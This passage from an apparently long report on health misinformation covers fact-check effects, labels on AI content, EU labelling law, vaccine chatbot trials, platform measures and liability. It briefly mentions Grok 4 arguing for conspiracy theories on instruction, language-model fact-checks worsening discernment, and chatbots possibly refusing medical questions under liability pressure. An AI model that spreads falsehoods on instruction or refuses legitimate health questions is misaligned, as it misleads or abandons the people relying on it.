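Discernment has a limitation too, because it gives true and false claims equal weight, although most people see many more true ones. Suppose someone reads 100 claims, 5 of them false, and the first fact-check in the table affects how she rates all of them. Her ratings of the false claims fall by a total of 1.8 points (5 × 0.35), while her ratings of the true claims fall by a total of about 10 (95 × 0.106). The fact-check removes more false belief than true belief only if more than about 23% of the claims she sees are false.

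That is a high share, though TikTok searches on health and politics may come close to it. The calculation also assumes that gaining a point of belief in a false claim does as much harm as losing a point of belief in a true one. Believing that a vaccine causes infertility could do far more damage than slightly doubting an accurate report about a hospital budget.

When the American participants answered again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the added doubt. Both the harm and the benefit of a single post therefore seem brief, but people who see warnings every day might not recover between them. The interventions generally did not change trust in institutions such as the media or scientists, and in Hong Kong none had a significant effect on belief either. The statements concerned politics, and the researchers had made up the false ones, so the results may not carry over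 to health claims people have heard before. Hoes and colleagues later amended their declaration of interests to include funding from Meta, which owns Facebook.

### Labels on AI-made content

A label identifying a post as AI-generated does not show whether the post is true. Such labels should matter most for images, because a photograph persuades people partly by seeming to record a real event. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels also made people slightly less willing to share the posts.

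An argument depends less on its source than a photograph does. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labelling the messages as AI-generated did not reduce this effect. Spearing and colleagues likewise found that the byline made no difference. A label is therefore more likely to help against a fake photograph of a hospital ward than against a fluent essay on vaccine ingredients.

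Several experiments found that AI labels made accurate health information less credible. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by a language model, and deliberately mislabelled some of them. People trusted the language model's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI, whoever had written them. If a health service honestly labels a good AI-written leaflet, some readers may trust it less than a worse one written by a person.

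AI labels may even make falsehoods more believable. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were true and half repeated known rumours. A red notice that a post was AI-generated lowered the credibility of the true posts by 0.21 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones. Li and Yang (2024) also found that labels could make misinformation seem slightly more accurate and people slightly more willing to share it.

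This may be because some readers see machines as more objective than people, and the label reminded them that a machine had written the post. This might be more common in China, where people tend to view AI more favourably. Lin and Zhang suggest adding a second notice that nobody has independently verified the content, with stricter warnings for medical information. They have not tested whether this works.

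Many people don't notice labels. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, told some of their 774 participants that AI had produced a short text about nutrition. Only 41.5% of them noticed, and being told made no difference to the average ratings. Those who noticed tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so labels may do least for the people most likely to be misled by false advice.

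### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has made labels compulsory since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lists the main duties. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must label it, as must anyone who publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest. The code is voluntary and offers practical steps for meeting these duties.

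Companies that make generative AI must also mark its output in a form that software can detect, often called a watermark. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the international law firm Goodwin, systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. The extension covered only the marking duty for those older systems, and the labelling duties have applied since 2 August. The business federation FEDIL gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

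The labelling rules have several gaps that affect health. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, nobody has to label a deepfake made before that date, which would exempt the fake videos of the Liverpool professor. AI-generated text needs a label only if it has had no human review or editorial control, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. A supplement company whose editor approves an AI-written article and takes responsibility for it may therefore not have to label it, even if its advice is bad.

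The Act also defines a deepfake by its resemblance to existing people, places or events, so it is less clear whether it covers a doctor invented by AI. These rules don't cover falsehoods made by people. Someone who impersonates a professor to sell probiotics is already breaking a platform's rules and is unlikely to add a label just because the law requires one. If honest publishers label their AI-generated videos and fraudsters don't, viewers may also assume that an unlabelled video is genuine.

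The company that makes the AI tool adds the watermarks, so they do not depend on the seller's honesty. A platform could use them to find and label synthetic doctors automatically. But a seller could switch to a tool that adds no watermark, and watermarks alone would not let a platform tell a fake doctor from a hospital's AI-generated training video.

### Vaccine chatbots

AI can also correct falsehoods, and conversations with chatbots have lowered belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But those experiments compared participants with people who had discussed something else. A health service needs to know whether a chatbot works better than its existing leaflet, which the experiments did not test.

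Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with official health information in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, or who were unsure. One group read official health information for at least three minutes. Two groups spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, one with its normal style and the other with a version that wrote no more than three sentences at a time. The researchers told both versions to encourage vaccination and gave them each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. A fourth group saw neither the information nor the chatbot.

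Parents rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year. The table shows the gain over parents who saw nothing.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official written information | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, normal style | 12.1 | 3.3 (could be chance) | 3.7 (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (could be chance) |

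At 45 days, only the written information had an effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero, but that does not prove it was better than the chatbots. It did 2.2 points better than the normal chatbot, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points in favour of the written information to 1.8 in favour of the chatbot. The trial provides only weak evidence that a short conversation works worse than a good web page, and none that it works better.

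The chatbots may also have done worse than the table suggests. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents began the session but left before giving their answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. If the parents who left were the ones most irritated by the chatbot, their answers would have lowered its average. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, but this works only if the parents who left were similar to those who stayed, after allowing for what the researchers knew about them.

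No group reported significantly more vaccinations by day 45. The trial was too small to rule out an effect, because its results were consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to about three times the odds. Parents may also have needed longer than 45 days to get an appointment.

An earlier American trial found that a chatbot beat a CDC brochure. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and answered the questions in the same session. A web page can help only people who read it, and Sehgal asked in TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* whether hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on the CDC's page. Nobody has shown that they would choose to spend that long with a chatbot either.

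### A chatbot that led to more bookings

A trial in China did find a change in behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, with 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15. Parents in half of the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the others received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. Most Chinese families have to pay for the vaccine themselves.

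After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of parents without it. Most of these were bookings, as only 17 girls in the chatbot group and 1 in the other group had received the vaccine. The researchers did not check whether the rest kept their appointments. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to have consulted a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%).

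This chatbot probably seemed to do more because about three quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, while parents in the other trial rated their likelihood of vaccinating at only 27 out of 100 on average. Longer use does not explain the difference, since the Chinese parents typically logged in once, for about three minutes, much the same as in the other trial. The Chinese chatbot did not make parents significantly more willing, but it seems to have helped willing parents act by answering questions about side effects, age limits, prices and appointments.

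If so, the chatbot worked more like the text-message reminders in the trial by Dai and colleagues than like a debate about falsehoods. The chatbot trial did not compare the chatbot with a leaflet or a reminder, so it is unclear how much of the gain required AI. Parents with the chatbot did get slightly better at recognising rumours, improving from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 4, while the other group stayed at 2.4.

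### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

On the social network X, users can ask Grok, the platform's own chatbot, whether a post is true, and other people can see its reply. Unlike the vaccine chatbots' corrections, Grok's appear beside the falsehood and reach people who never asked for them, but its wrong answers can mislead those people too.

DeVerna and colleagues cite a preliminary December 2025 study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which suggests that AI systems can give accurate guidance and correct dangerous misinformation. They also cite their own 2024 experiment, which found that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

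A chatbot that checks facts can leave readers worse informed even if it is usually right. Suppose that readers already reject a headline about microchips in vaccines and already believe a true one about a measles outbreak in their county. If the chatbot correctly rejects the first, they learn nothing, but if it wrongly casts doubt on the second, they may stop believing something true. Its accuracy on the claims that readers get wrong matters more than its average accuracy.

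Models have improved since 2024 and presumably make fewer such mistakes. But a public fact-checker's reliability also depends on who controls its instructions. Grok 4 argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to.

### What platforms could do

The posts that fact-checkers flagged on Facebook in early 2021 accounted for very little of the lost willingness to be vaccinated. With the middle-case inputs from the estimate of deaths, removing every flagged post would have prevented about 35 deaths over six months, while cutting views of the unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts by 10% would have prevented about 160. Both figures assume that users would have seen nothing about vaccines in place of those posts, and nobody has tested either measure in a real campaign.

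Limiting unflagged posts would be harder to justify, because many of them were accurate. A platform could limit posts whose headlines strongly suggest a vaccine is dangerous, the feature that best predicted harm in the Facebook experiments. But in November 2017, such a system might have hidden accurate news that parents needed, that Sanofi's dengue vaccine could harm some children. Users who learned the news had been hidden would also have good reason to distrust the platform. Adding context might be safer, for example a note that doctors had not established why the man in the *Chicago Tribune* story died.

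Removing deepfakes of real doctors doesn't involve this dilemma, since the doctor can confirm that the video is fake, but it has to happen quickly. If most people watch a video in its first few days, banning the account after six weeks, as TikTok did with the Liverpool professor, prevents very little harm. Platforms could set a deadline for handling doctors' impersonation complaints and publish how often they meet it, but the seller could still open another account.

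DeVerna and colleagues recommend that platforms withhold AI-made health content from wide distribution until experts have vetted it. This would probably keep most fake doctors from reaching a wide audience. But they also say that AI systems produce and personalise health content faster than anyone can review it, so there seem to be too few reviewers to carry out the recommendation. Vetting could also delay a hospital's accurate video along with false claims that fruit cures cancer.

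They also want chatbots to treat health questions as a separate category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. That should stop a chatbot from describing an invented disease, because no vetted source would mention it. But people whose questions those sources don't cover, including some who have no doctor to ask, would get no answer.

### Reporting harm and paying for it

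DeVerna and colleagues want harm from AI to be reported much as side effects of medicines are. Users would have a right to retrieve their own health conversations, so that a doctor could see exactly what the chatbot wrote. Harmful exchanges would go into a shared record, and AI companies would add the ones they had flagged themselves.

Reports alone cannot show how common the harm is. If a register received 50 reports of chatbots dismissing a heart attack as indigestion, those reports could represent a tiny or a large fraction of the conversations about chest pain. Companies would also have to disclose how many such conversations took place. Even then, they would be reporting on themselves, so DeVerna and colleagues want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems, in every language the systems serve. The European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers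 data, but the platforms have fallen well short of complying. Wider access also increases the risk that someone's medical conversations will leak.

Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm as well as record it. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held that Google was still responsible for them even though it advised users to check them. The ruling is preliminary and concerns harm to reputations, not illness.

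DeVerna and colleagues want American legislators to apply the same reasoning to harmful AI-generated health content and to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. This could make the advice more careful. It could also lead companies to have their chatbots refuse medical questions, which would harm people if the good advice they lost outweighed the bad advice they avoided.

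### Regaining trust in health authorities

There is much less evidence on how health authorities can regain trust than on how they lose it. In the experiments by Hoes and colleagues, a pair of posts did not change trust in scientists or the government, so a short campaign seems unlikely to rebuild it. The most encouraging evidence comes from Pakistan, where the effect on vaccination was smaller for children born after vaccinators began working with religious leaders, though other changes could explain that.

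Authorities might do better to work through people the public still trusts. A survey of 2,205 American adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reported by TechTarget, found that trust in the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about 50% between 2022 and 2025. Trust in local public health officials fell less, from 82% to 70%, and most Americans still trust their own doctor. But nobody has tested whether people trust a message more when it comes from a local official, or whether they trust the official less for passing on a message from the CDC.

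### The interventions compared

The table lists the interventions with the strongest evidence of benefit first. The second column shows which step between a falsehood and an illness each intervention acts on.

| Intervention | Step | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to book a vaccine | From intention to vaccination | Strong: a trial with 93,354 patients that measured vaccinations | Do not correct false beliefs |
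| Access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks | From intention to vaccination | Fairly strong: a trial in 180 school classes, though mostly of bookings | No comparison with a leaflet or reminder |
| Official written information | Intention | Fairly strong: a gain that lasted 45 days | No detectable rise in vaccinations |
| Correcting a specific claim | Belief | Moderate: several experiments, few of them on health | Effects can fade within a week; may lower belief in true claims |
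| A three-minute chatbot conversation | Intention | Moderate: an immediate gain, but no better than written information | No clear effect after 45 days |
| Labels on AI-made content | Belief | Mixed: some effect on images, little on arguments | Can make true information less credible and false information more so |
| General warnings about AI | Belief | Weak: lower trust in AI, but no clear protection against a particular falsehood | May put people off good advice |
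| Limiting the spread of misleading posts | Exposure | Indirect: estimates from Facebook data | Could hide accurate safety news |
| Removing fake doctors | Exposure | Individual cases only | Often too late; sellers can return |
| Incident reports and access for researchers | Measuring the harm | None yet: a proposal | Privacy; depends on companies' cooperation |
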